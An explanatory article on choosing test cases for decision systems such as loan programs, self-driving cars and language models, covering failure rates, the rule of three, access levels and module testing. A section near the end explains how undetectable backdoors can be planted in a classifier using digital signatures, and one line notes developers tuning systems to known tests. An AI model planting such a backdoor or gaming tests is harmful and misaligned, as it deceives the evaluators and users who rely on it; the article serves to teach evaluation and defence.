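# Choosing Test Cases from Knowledge of How a Decision System Works

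## The problem of having far more possible inputs than tests

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Some programs make decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, whether an object in a camera image is a pedestrian, or how to answer a question. An evaluator wants to know whether such a program decides correctly in every situation where it may be used, but there are nearly always too many situations to test. So the evaluator tests a few and infers from the results how the program will behave in the rest. How reliable that inference is depends largely on how much the evaluator knows about how the program makes decisions.

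A decision system is any program or trained model that maps a described situation to a decision. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap for testing military systems, counts even a pressure-triggered landmine as one, because the mine selects among alternatives using information from its surroundings. They don't use the word "decision" to imply awareness. A formula that scores job applicants is also a decision system, as is a large language model (a neural network trained on text to produce text) that an insurer uses to sort claims.

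### Inputs and the attempt to try them all

The input space is the set of all possible inputs to the system. A single input can be large. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) counts a whole list of values as one input and, for an interactive program, a whole sequence of entries starting from a reset. By that convention, one input to a chatbot is the entire conversation up to the reply. A test point is one input that an evaluator chooses to test, together with the conditions of the run.

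The running example is a bank's loan-screening program that reads ten fields from each application, including the applicant's income band, the age of the account and the channel through which the application arrived. Each field has ten levels, so there are 10^10, or ten billion, possible applications. The program's only fault is that it wrongly approves every application that combines the top income band, the newest account band and the phone channel. The other seven fields can take any value, so the fault affects ten million applications, or 1 in 1,000 if every application is equally likely.

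A fault of this kind is realistic, though not the most common kind. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports on studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two parameters triggered most software failures. Progressively fewer failures needed three, four or more, and nearly all involved no more than six.

Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) shows why testing every input can be impractical, using the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in a computer at his university. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16. At some tens of microseconds each, running them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them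 to be right. This reasoning led to Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Faster machines have not removed the difficulty. A processor doing a billion multiplications a second would get through Dijkstra's set in about seven months. But current processors multiply 64-bit integers, which form 2^128 possible pairs, and testing them all at the same speed would take roughly 10^22 years. Dijkstra expected something like this, since he thought people enlarge their problems to fit their equipment.

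The loan program is small enough that a computer processing a thousand applications a second could run all ten billion in about 116 days. But someone would still have to check whether each decision was right, and a loan officer who spent five minutes on each would need about 95,000 years without a break. With ten more fields of ten levels each, just running the applications would take about three billion years.

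### Oracles, use and failure

The loan officer is acting as an oracle, the testing term for whatever the evaluator uses to determine which decision would have been right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns "acceptable", "not acceptable" or, for some records, nothing. The paper compares this with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but nobody has one outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

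In the loan example, the bank's written lending policy could serve as a partial oracle. For cases the policy doesn't cover, a person has to judge the system's decision, and that person's time may well limit the number of tests more than computing does.

Inputs also differ in how often they turn up. The operational distribution gives the frequency of each input when the system is in real use. Frankl and colleagues write it as a function Q that assigns every input t in the input space D a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to one. Let σ(t) be 1 if the system decides t wrongly and 0 if it decides t correctly. The probability that the system fails on the next input it meets in use is then

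θ = Σ Q(t) · σ(t), summed over every t in D.

An evaluator who knew σ for every input would not need to test. Q is also hard to get. Frankl and colleagues concede that a point-by-point profile is far too detailed to obtain for many applications, and that even a crude approximation takes considerable work.

The failure region is the set of all inputs that cause a failure, which are those with σ(t) = 1. *VPP-ART* (2021), a paper on spreading random tests over an input space, uses the term the same way. Frankl and colleagues call this the failure set and use "failure region" for the part of it that one particular repair removes. In the loan program, the two are the same if the programmers repair the whole fault at once.

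"Failure rate" also has two meanings, and confusing them does more harm. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the share of all possible inputs that fail, counting each input equally. Frankl and colleagues weight each input by how often it occurs in use. The loan program's rate of 1 in 1,000 is unweighted. Real applicants are not spread evenly over the ten billion combinations, so the bank's failure rate in use could be much higher or lower.

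Failure regions also differ in shape. Huang and colleagues describe three shapes, which are easiest to picture in a square input space: a solid block, a narrow strip, and isolated points. Earlier studies had found that failing inputs tend to lie next to one another, and that blocks and strips are more common than points. The loan fault fits this pattern, because a failing application still fails after a change to any of the seven fields that play no part in the fault. One test inside the region can therefore represent ten million applications, if the evaluator has some reason to run a test there.

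### What the evaluator can reach

Where such a reason comes from depends on how much access the tester has to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing and adds "outside-the-box". The table applies these levels of access to the loan program.

| Access | What the evaluator can reach | In the loan example |
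|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the evaluator's own design, and the resulting outputs | Submit applications and read "approve" or "decline" |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as a neural network's activations or output probabilities | Also read the score behind each decision |
| White-box | The full system; for a neural network, its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it | Read the rule that joins the three fields |
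| Outside-the-box | Material about the system: training data, methods, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Read the memo on why phone applications have a rule of their own |

A network's weights are the numbers it has learned, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a given input. Gradients measure how the network's output changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on examples the evaluator chooses. Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access between grey-box and white-box access. It lets an evaluator run any process on the system indirectly, but not copy its parameters.

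Casper and colleagues classify access to source code as outside-the-box access. That makes sense for a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. But in a rule-based program the code is the decision procedure, so reading it is white-box access.

Other authors define these access levels differently, so readers of a report that calls an audit "grey-box" need to check what access the auditor had. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the grey-box investigator typically works for a company that deploys someone else's model, and has its logs, prompts and records of tool use but no access to its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box.

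*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, which a single scale combines. An evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. Time is often short. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

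### When one result bears on another

Suppose the loan program correctly approves an application that came in through a branch, with the top income band, the newest account and everything else in order. The evaluator can infer from this how the program will treat a phone application with the other nine fields unchanged, if the evaluator has grounds to think that the program ignores the channel. Here that belief would predict the program's behaviour correctly for almost all applications, but it would be wrong for exactly the ones that trigger the fault.

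An evaluator can infer something about one input from a result on another only if there is reason to think that the system treats the two alike. That reason comes from a decision model, which is the evaluator's own account of what drives the system's decisions, definite enough to predict them. Porter and colleagues argue that an evaluator must either test every scenario or test some and generalize, and that valid generalization is impossible without a model. Dijkstra had reached much the same conclusion from his multiplier example. He argued that a tester who treats the mechanism as a black box can only sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases, so the only hope is to take its structure into account.

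Engineers in other fields rely on such models constantly. Test pilots know from aerodynamics roughly where an aircraft's limits lie, so they can test near those limits and infer that the aircraft is safe in between, without flying it at every combination of speed and altitude. The same theory applies to the next aircraft, but Porter and colleagues point out that no comparable theory carries over between decision systems, since two programs may do the same job by quite different means. They contrast a landmine with a sentry robot built to shoot enemies who come too close. The task is much the same, but everybody knows what sets off a landmine and can infer, without a trial, that it will not tell a soldier from a civilian. With the robot, an evaluator has to find out what it uses to recognize an enemy.

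An evaluator's model of how a system works can be wrong even when every test has gone well. Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained and tested where a kerb or a bank of earth marks the edge of the road. The car appears to detect road edges, but it has learned to detect a rise in the ground, so it drives off a cliff, where the ground falls away. The car used the same method in the tests, so the evaluator's account of that method was already wrong then. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to look for any behaviour they failed to predict, good or bad, because an unexpected success damages the grounds for generalizing as much as an unexpected failure does.

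A decision model can be incomplete or not strictly true, as long as it predicts well enough for the purpose. Testers without inside access to the system can use one too. A black-box tester who spreads tests evenly across the input space, assuming that failing inputs cluster, is using a very simple decision model, and so is a tester who tries extreme values on a hunch. Both are relying on assumptions that may be right but that they have not yet checked.

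### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Porter and colleagues' claim needs one qualification. An evaluator who draws test points at random from the operational distribution can estimate θ without knowing how the system works, because random sampling justifies generalizing from the test points to that distribution. The estimate applies to the stream of inputs as a whole, and does not show whether the phone application on the desk will get the right decision or where the failures are.

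Testing has two aims that call for different test points, and Frankl and colleagues name them debug testing and operational testing. The debug tester wants to find failures so that someone can repair them, and favours inputs that look likely to fail. The operational tester wants to know how reliable the system already is, and picks each input with the probability it has in use. A tester who holds the account band at "newest" and the channel at "phone" while stepping through the ten income bands will see the loan program fail once in ten tries. These tests are very good at finding the fault, but the one-in-ten rate is not a usable estimate of how often customers run into it. When tests are not drawn from the operational distribution, the proportion that fail need not bear any relation to the failure rate in use.

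Either operational testing or debug testing can leave the more reliable program. In the simplest case that Frankl and colleagues analyse, a program has one failure region, which each user input hits with probability q and each test hits with probability d. The first failing test leads to a perfect repair, so the expected failure probability after T tests is q(1 − d)^T. Operational tests hit the region as often as users do, so their d equals q. Debug testing therefore does better whenever the tester's guesses about which inputs will fail give a d greater than q.

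That simple rule breaks down when there are several failure regions, because a method that is very good at exposing failures may mostly find faults that users rarely encounter. If a system fails extremely rarely, operational testing will almost never catch a failure. Debug testing is then the only real hope of improving the system further, but it cannot demonstrate the improvement. The analysis assumes a perfect oracle and perfect repairs, so it is useful for understanding the trade-off but cannot predict the results of a particular project.

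An evaluator who wants both can work in this order. First, they work out what a given number of tests could show without any knowledge of how the system decides. Next, they learn how it decides from documents, code or experiments, and judge whether deeper access would improve the tests enough to be worth requesting. They then use the resulting model of the system's decisions to choose test cases. Depending on the system, they might group inputs that it seems to treat alike and test the edges and combinations of those groups, use a neural network's internal activity to pick cases, or compare inputs that differ only in one suspicious cue. Because these tests are deliberately unrepresentative, the evaluator has to correct for how they were chosen before quoting any failure rate. Last, they check the decision model itself against a random sample from real use, which also helps them decide when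 to stop.

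## What testing from the outside can establish

An evaluator with only black-box access can bound how often a decision system fails if the test points are drawn at random from the inputs that matter. If the system fails on a share θ of those inputs, one random test misses the failures with probability 1 − θ. The draws are independent, so n tests all miss them with probability (1 − θ)^n.

Suppose the evaluator of the loan program draws applications at random, with equal probability, from all ten billion. Each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of combining the top income band, the newest account and the phone channel. An evaluator who runs a thousand tests therefore has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of missing that combination every time and seeing no wrong approvals. Solving 0.999^n = 0.05 gives n = 2,994.2, so an evaluator needs 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of finding the fault at least once.

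### The rule of three

In practice the evaluator doesn't know θ and has to estimate an upper bound from n tests without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which a run with no failures would have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − θ)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − θ) ≈ −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000.

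The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run of n tests would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this program has a 95% chance of being under the limit, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before testing.

The table shows how the number of tests grows. The last column allows the loan officer the same five minutes per decision as before.

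| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Officer's time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 28 years without a break |

The formula does not depend on the size of the input space, so three thousand tests without a failure support the same claim about the loan program as about a chatbot with vastly more possible conversations.

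However, the claim covers only the stream of inputs that the tests came from. If the bank starts a telephone campaign aimed at wealthy new customers, the loan fault will occur far more often than 1 in 1,000, and nobody could have predicted the increase from the earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

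A large language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The formula still works if every test is a fresh draw of both prompt and reply. But running one prompt a thousand times samples only one prompt from the stream, so the results show only how the model responds to that prompt.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator can still make a weaker claim. Repairing the fault is a bigger problem because it creates a new program. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

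Mistakes by the oracle also weaken the claim. If the loan officer misses half of the wrong approvals at random, the evaluator needs twice as many tests to establish the same limit. If the officer's lending policy doesn't cover the cases the system gets wrong, the officer will mark every failing test as correct, and running more tests won't reveal the fault.

### Very high reliability

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may carry many systems this important.

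Two NASA engineers worked out in 1993 how much testing such a requirement would take. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat each input as an independent trial with failure probability p. A system that receives K inputs an hour then fails at some point during t hours with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt),

which is one minus the chance of missing the failure region in Kt tests. If the system handles ten inputs a second and may fail with probability 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight, p can be no more than about 2.8 × 10^-15. Its mean time to failure is then about 10^10 hours. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years.

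Butler and Finelli also examined the usual proposals for avoiding this wait. One was to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. In one program they studied, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and just waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

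Another proposal, to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, reduces the testing needed only if the versions fail independently. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in 10^12. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independent versions would produce. Without independence, the evaluator has to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

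Systems that make few decisions are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected wait for a failure at the same required rate drops to 1.32 years. At one input a month, it drops to 16 days. A loan program could benefit because a computer can process applications much faster than customers send them, though Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

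Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failure. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability of a further t clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So a thousand hours of testing without a failure justify even odds on another thousand, and the same odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who starts out confident can claim more, but the extra confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

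A developer's good record is only weak evidence for such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects and the observer had no prior view of it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the question about twenty years after first raising it and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the remaining doubt was more about the test equipment and the oracle. They also denied setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, although later writers had attributed figures such as one failure in 10,000 demands to them. They thought the limit depended on the system, the evidence about it and how much testing someone can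 pay for.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the most critical class of software. But another part of the standard states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

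In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organization, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

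That assumes the cars kill nobody during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the evaluator would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. At the time of their calculation, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would have been enough evidence that the cars' injury rate was no higher than the human rate.

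The mileages follow from the formulas and don't go out of date, but the number of years depended on the size of test fleets in 2016. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticized estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a run with no failures.

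A different objection is that the calculation ignores everything about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher argued that nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions. The researcher and colleagues had therefore reworked the problem to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove and that the final confidence depended heavily on the initial confidence.

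### Getting more from each test

Many evaluators have to work from the outside. According to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), most of them will access AI systems through an API, an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs. It recommends listing the categories and variations of input in advance, then choosing a suitable number of test cases from each.

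Spreading tests evenly over a list of categories covers every category, but it finds a hidden fault faster only if the categories match something the system responds to. Suppose the loan evaluator spreads a thousand tests evenly over the ten channels, and the fault affects only phone applications with the top income band and the newest account. A hundred tests go to phone applications, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of having that income band and account age. The chance that all hundred miss the fault is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, compared with 36.8% for a thousand purely random tests.

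Outsiders have better methods than this, but the advantage of each depends on an extra assumption. Adaptive random testing, which Huang and colleagues survey, assumes that failing inputs lie close together. In a common version, the tester generates ten random candidates before each test and runs the one farthest from its nearest neighbour among the tests already run. If failures cluster, inputs near a passing test are less likely to fail, so it is better to test elsewhere.

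Chen and Merkel (2008) showed in *An Upper Bound on Software Testing Effectiveness* that, without information about where the failures are, no method can cut the number of tests that random testing needs by more than about half, however well it spreads them. Suppose the failure region is one of a thousand equal tiles in a square input space. A tester who knows the layout of the tiles, but not which one fails, can test each tile once and will find the failure after 500.5 tests on average. Random testing takes 1,000 on average.

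The loan program would probably yield much less. A natural way to measure the distance between two applications is to count the fields on which they differ, but two applications that trigger the fault can differ on seven of the ten. A tester who doesn't know which three fields matter puts most of the effort into varying the other seven. The resulting tests also no longer represent real use, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them directly, and estimating a failure rate from them requires weights.

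A tester can also estimate the probability that the next test will show a new kind of behaviour, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. The tester sorts the system's responses into kinds, counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once, and divides by the number of tests. If an evaluator holds 2,000 conversations with an insurer's chatbot and six kinds of reply have each appeared exactly once, the estimate is 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

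To see why this works, let p be the probability of one kind of behaviour. The chance that it stays hidden for n tests and then appears on the next is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tests is np(1 − p)^(n−1). The second expression divided by n differs from the first only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to one for rare behaviour. Summing over all kinds of behaviour gives the Good–Turing estimate.

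Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash. The kinds of behaviour might be the parts of the code that an input reaches, though observing these takes slightly more than black-box access. If any undiscovered failure would also appear as a new kind of behaviour, the chance of seeing a new kind is an upper estimate of the chance of hitting such a failure. The estimate also assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break that assumption by building new inputs from interesting earlier ones, and Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied the resulting bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*.

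A failure in the loan program would not look new, because a wrong approval looks exactly like a right one. From the outside the program has two behaviours, "approve" and "decline", and the evaluator will soon have seen both many times. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, although the fault may remain undetected.

For language models, the problem is often the cost of running a large benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used the answers of earlier models to choose a small subset of questions that would predict a new model's score on the whole set. One of their methods groups questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, tests one question from each group, and weights it by its group's size. With 100 selected questions, they could estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark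 of about 14,000 questions, with an average error of about two percentage points. A random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.6 points when the model gets 70% right.

The method assumes that questions that were similar for earlier models will also be similar for the new one. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested that assumption with 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Prediction worked best when the new model resembled the old ones and became much worse when the new model was more accurate than any of them. In that case, none of the existing methods consistently beat the average of a random sample. Testing on fewer questions is therefore more reliable for a minor variant of a familiar model than for a model that does something new. Even a perfect prediction gives only the benchmark score, which may differ from the failure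 rate in use.

### Causes that the tests never separate

Porter and colleagues imagine a car that detects a rise in the ground rather than the edge of the road. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know which of the two it detects. On any road with a kerb, both explanations predict that the car will stay on the road. Under Bayes' rule, each test result multiplies the odds between two explanations by the probability of that result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. On kerbed roads this ratio is always one, so even ten million tests leave the odds unchanged. A single simulated test at a cliff, where the road has an edge but the ground doesn't rise, would show which explanation is right.

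The rule of three is still correct. Ten million tests on kerbed roads without a failure show that the car rarely leaves the road when there is a kerb, but they put no limit on its failure rate beside a cliff, which could be 100%.

Standard calculations of statistical uncertainty rest on the assumption that the factors varied in a test are the ones that determine the outcome. That assumption is safe for an aircraft, but with a decision system, the evaluator may vary one factor while the system responds to another that happens to change with it. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers who see an unexpected change in a system's behaviour to find out whether it used the right information badly or used different information.

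An outsider can also run the decisive test if the interface allows it, but must first suspect that the two cues might not always occur together. Models trained on data often learn such shortcuts. A developer who knows the test procedure in advance can create the same problem by tuning the system to what the tests contain.

### Planted behaviour that queries cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some systems, no outsider, however clever, can think of every such test. They studied backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a system's decision by slightly altering the input. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm could then sell applicants a service that tells them how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier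 approves the loan.

Their theorem depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, a dishonest trainer can use any training procedure and still plant a backdoor that no efficient tester limited to queries can detect. "Efficient" means the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The tester may choose any inputs, in any order, and still cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered classifier and the honest one disagree.

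The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. If, for illustration, one input in 2^128 carried a valid signature, the rule of three would require about 10^39 random tests. Adaptive random testing would not help, because the clean results give no clue to where the valid signatures are. Good–Turing would not help either, because nothing unusual would appear in the results.

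The theorem shows that deliberately planted backdoors are possible, but not how common they are. An accidental fault like the one in the loan program has no cryptography protecting it. A clean run of random tests is still good evidence about how the system treats honest applicants, who will almost never trigger the backdoor by chance. But a failure rate averaged over ordinary use is the wrong measure when someone can choose inputs to exploit the system.

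Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from anyone reading the model, so an evaluator with white-box access might well notice it and reject the model, even without being able to trigger it. For two simple kinds of neural network, they also proved that an efficient tester cannot detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger because a white-box tester can run every check available to a black-box tester and also inspect the internals. The proof covers only those constructions and further assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard.

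They also considered defences that don't require anyone to find the backdoor. One is to average the classifier's output over many copies of each input, each with a little noise added, so that a small change by the key-holder has little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the key-holder's change, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

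## Finding out how the system decides

An evaluator who has access to more than a system's inputs and outputs should first work out how the system reaches its decisions. Porter and colleagues describe a procedure for this in their roadmap, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that works for the US Defense Department. The evaluator obtains a decision model, judges whether that way of deciding could work at all, and then tests whether the model predicts the system's behaviour.

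The middle step takes little effort and can save a lot of testing, because showing that a method is bound to fail takes much less evidence than showing that it works. For example, if a self-driving car finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines, we can tell without a trial that it will fail on a dirt track.

### What the system decides and how it is built

A system may make only some of the decisions in a task, so the evaluator starts by listing the ones it makes. Porter and colleagues distinguish decisions about what the situation is, what to aim for and what to do next. A mine-clearing robot might choose its own path and judge which objects are mines, but leave a person to decide whether to disarm them. A loan program might make one decision about which income band an applicant's payslips indicate and another about whether to approve the loan.

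The evaluator then places the system on two scales. The first runs from rules that a person can read to learned numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Porter and colleagues call these two ends "symbolic" and "sub-symbolic". The second runs from separate modules, each passing its results to the next, to a single block that turns all the inputs into outputs. Systems with readable rules tend to have separate modules, and learned systems tend to be single blocks, but mixtures are common. For example, an insurer might use a large language model to extract the facts from a claim and then apply written rules to those facts.

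| How the system is built | How to obtain a decision model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rules, usually in modules | Read the design | Large sets of rules are hard to follow and may leave gaps |
| Learned modules that exchange readable information | Trace what passes between the modules and test each one | Modules that work alone may fail together |
| One large learned block | Infer the method from inputs and outputs | Needs a great many realistic inputs |

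The landmine and the sentry robot show how much testing evaluators can avoid by knowing how a system decides. For the mine, they only have to establish how much pressure sets it off and how soil or age changes that amount. Suppose the robot might recognize an enemy by any of five cues, such as a uniform or a weapon, and each cue is either present or absent. Evaluators would then have to test 32 combinations at every distance and in every kind of weather. If the design shows that the robot uses only two of the cues, they have to test only four combinations in each of those conditions. This reduction depends on the design documents being right, which evaluators still have to check.

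### Reading the design

When the rules are readable, the evaluator can find out which information matters by reading them instead of running experiments. Someone reading the loan program's code would find the special rule for phone applications from wealthy new customers, a fault that a thousand random tests could easily miss. They would see from the bank's lending policy that the rule is wrong, and could confirm with one test that the program follows it.

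Most real rule sets are harder to read. A program may have hundreds of rules that override one another, and a person can understand each one without being able to predict what they do together. Rules can also leave gaps, because developers often write them by asking experts how they decide, and people aren't aware of everything that goes into their own decisions. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend using automated tools early to run the rules across the range of likely situations and look for any that the rules handle badly or not at all.

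They also expected that reading a system's design would be enough on its own in fewer and fewer cases, because fully rule-based systems usually perform worse than learned ones on the tasks developers care about.

### Testing modules alone and in chains

A system made of learned modules is easier to study than a single learned block if the modules exchange information that a person can read. Porter and colleagues give the example of a vision system that recognizes manufactured objects. The first module finds edges in the pixels, the second turns edges into corners, and the third builds shapes from the corners. The fourth works out which shapes belong to the same object, and the last recognizes the object from the arrangement of its shapes. The evaluator may not know how the first module finds edges, but knows that it passes on only edges.

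Because the information between modules is readable, the evaluator can make it up. To test the shape-building module, they feed it invented corners and check the shapes that come out, without needing any photographs. They do this for each module separately and then test growing chains from both ends:

1. From the input end, they give images to the first module, then to the first two together, then to the first three.
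2. From the output end, they give invented shapes to the last module, then run the last two together on suitable invented inputs, and so on backwards.

Each step adds one module, so if a chain of three fails where the chain of two worked, the evaluator has good reason to check the new module and its connection to its neighbour first.

Testing the modules separately is not enough because errors accumulate. If each of the five modules is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, then the whole system is right about 95% of the time (0.99^5). It could do much worse. The shape-building module may have scored 99% on tidy corners the evaluator invented, but in use it receives the earlier modules' output, including their mistakes.

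Two modules can each meet their own specifications and still fail when combined. Suppose one module of a loan system reads payslips and reports an income band from 1 to 10, or 0 if the payslip is illegible. The next module approves or declines the loan, and its developers tested it on bands 1 to 10. Both modules pass their own tests, but nobody has checked what the second does with a 0. Feedback makes the system's behavior even harder to predict, because a later module's output can change an earlier module's input.

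Porter and colleagues let each project choose the length of the chains based on how much risk it can accept. They also suggest disabling modules or feeding them corrupted data to see how well the rest of the system works. When a developer replaces a module or a sensor, everything downstream may behave differently, so the evaluator has to repeat some of the chain tests.

### Inferring the method from data

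When the system is a single learned block, the evaluator has to vary the inputs systematically and see how the outputs change. For an image classifier, this might mean measuring how much each part of a picture contributes to the label.

Getting enough realistic inputs is difficult. Recorded data works for a system that only classifies what it receives. But a drone that can't make out an object might fly around it for a better view, and a recording can't show what the drone would have seen from there. A simulator would let the drone move, but it has to reproduce whatever the drone responds to, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Porter and colleagues saw no easy way around this. Live trials avoid the problem but are slow, expensive and possibly unsafe.

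### Fitting a surrogate

Once the evaluator can run the system, they can fit a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is most useful when each run is slow, because it can predict thousands of results in the time the system takes to produce one.

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, describe a method for systems with numerical inputs, such as an aircraft autopilot. They assume that the oracle gives each test a score rather than just a pass or fail. A positive score is a pass, a negative score is a failure, and a score far from zero is a clear case of either. The evaluator then works as follows:

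1. Run the real system on a set of random inputs and record the scores. If passes or failures are rare, create more inputs that lie between known examples of the rarer result, and run those too.
2. Fit the surrogate to 80% of the results. Use it to predict the other 20%, and call the average size of its errors e.
3. Generate a new input and let the surrogate predict its score.
4. Add and subtract e. If the whole range is on one side of zero, accept the prediction without running the system.
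5. If the range includes zero, run the real system, add the result to the data and refit the surrogate.

Suppose e is 2. A predicted score of 8 gives a range from 6 to 10, so the evaluator counts the test as a pass. A predicted score of −1 gives a range from −3 to 1, which includes both passing and failing scores, so the evaluator has to run the real system.

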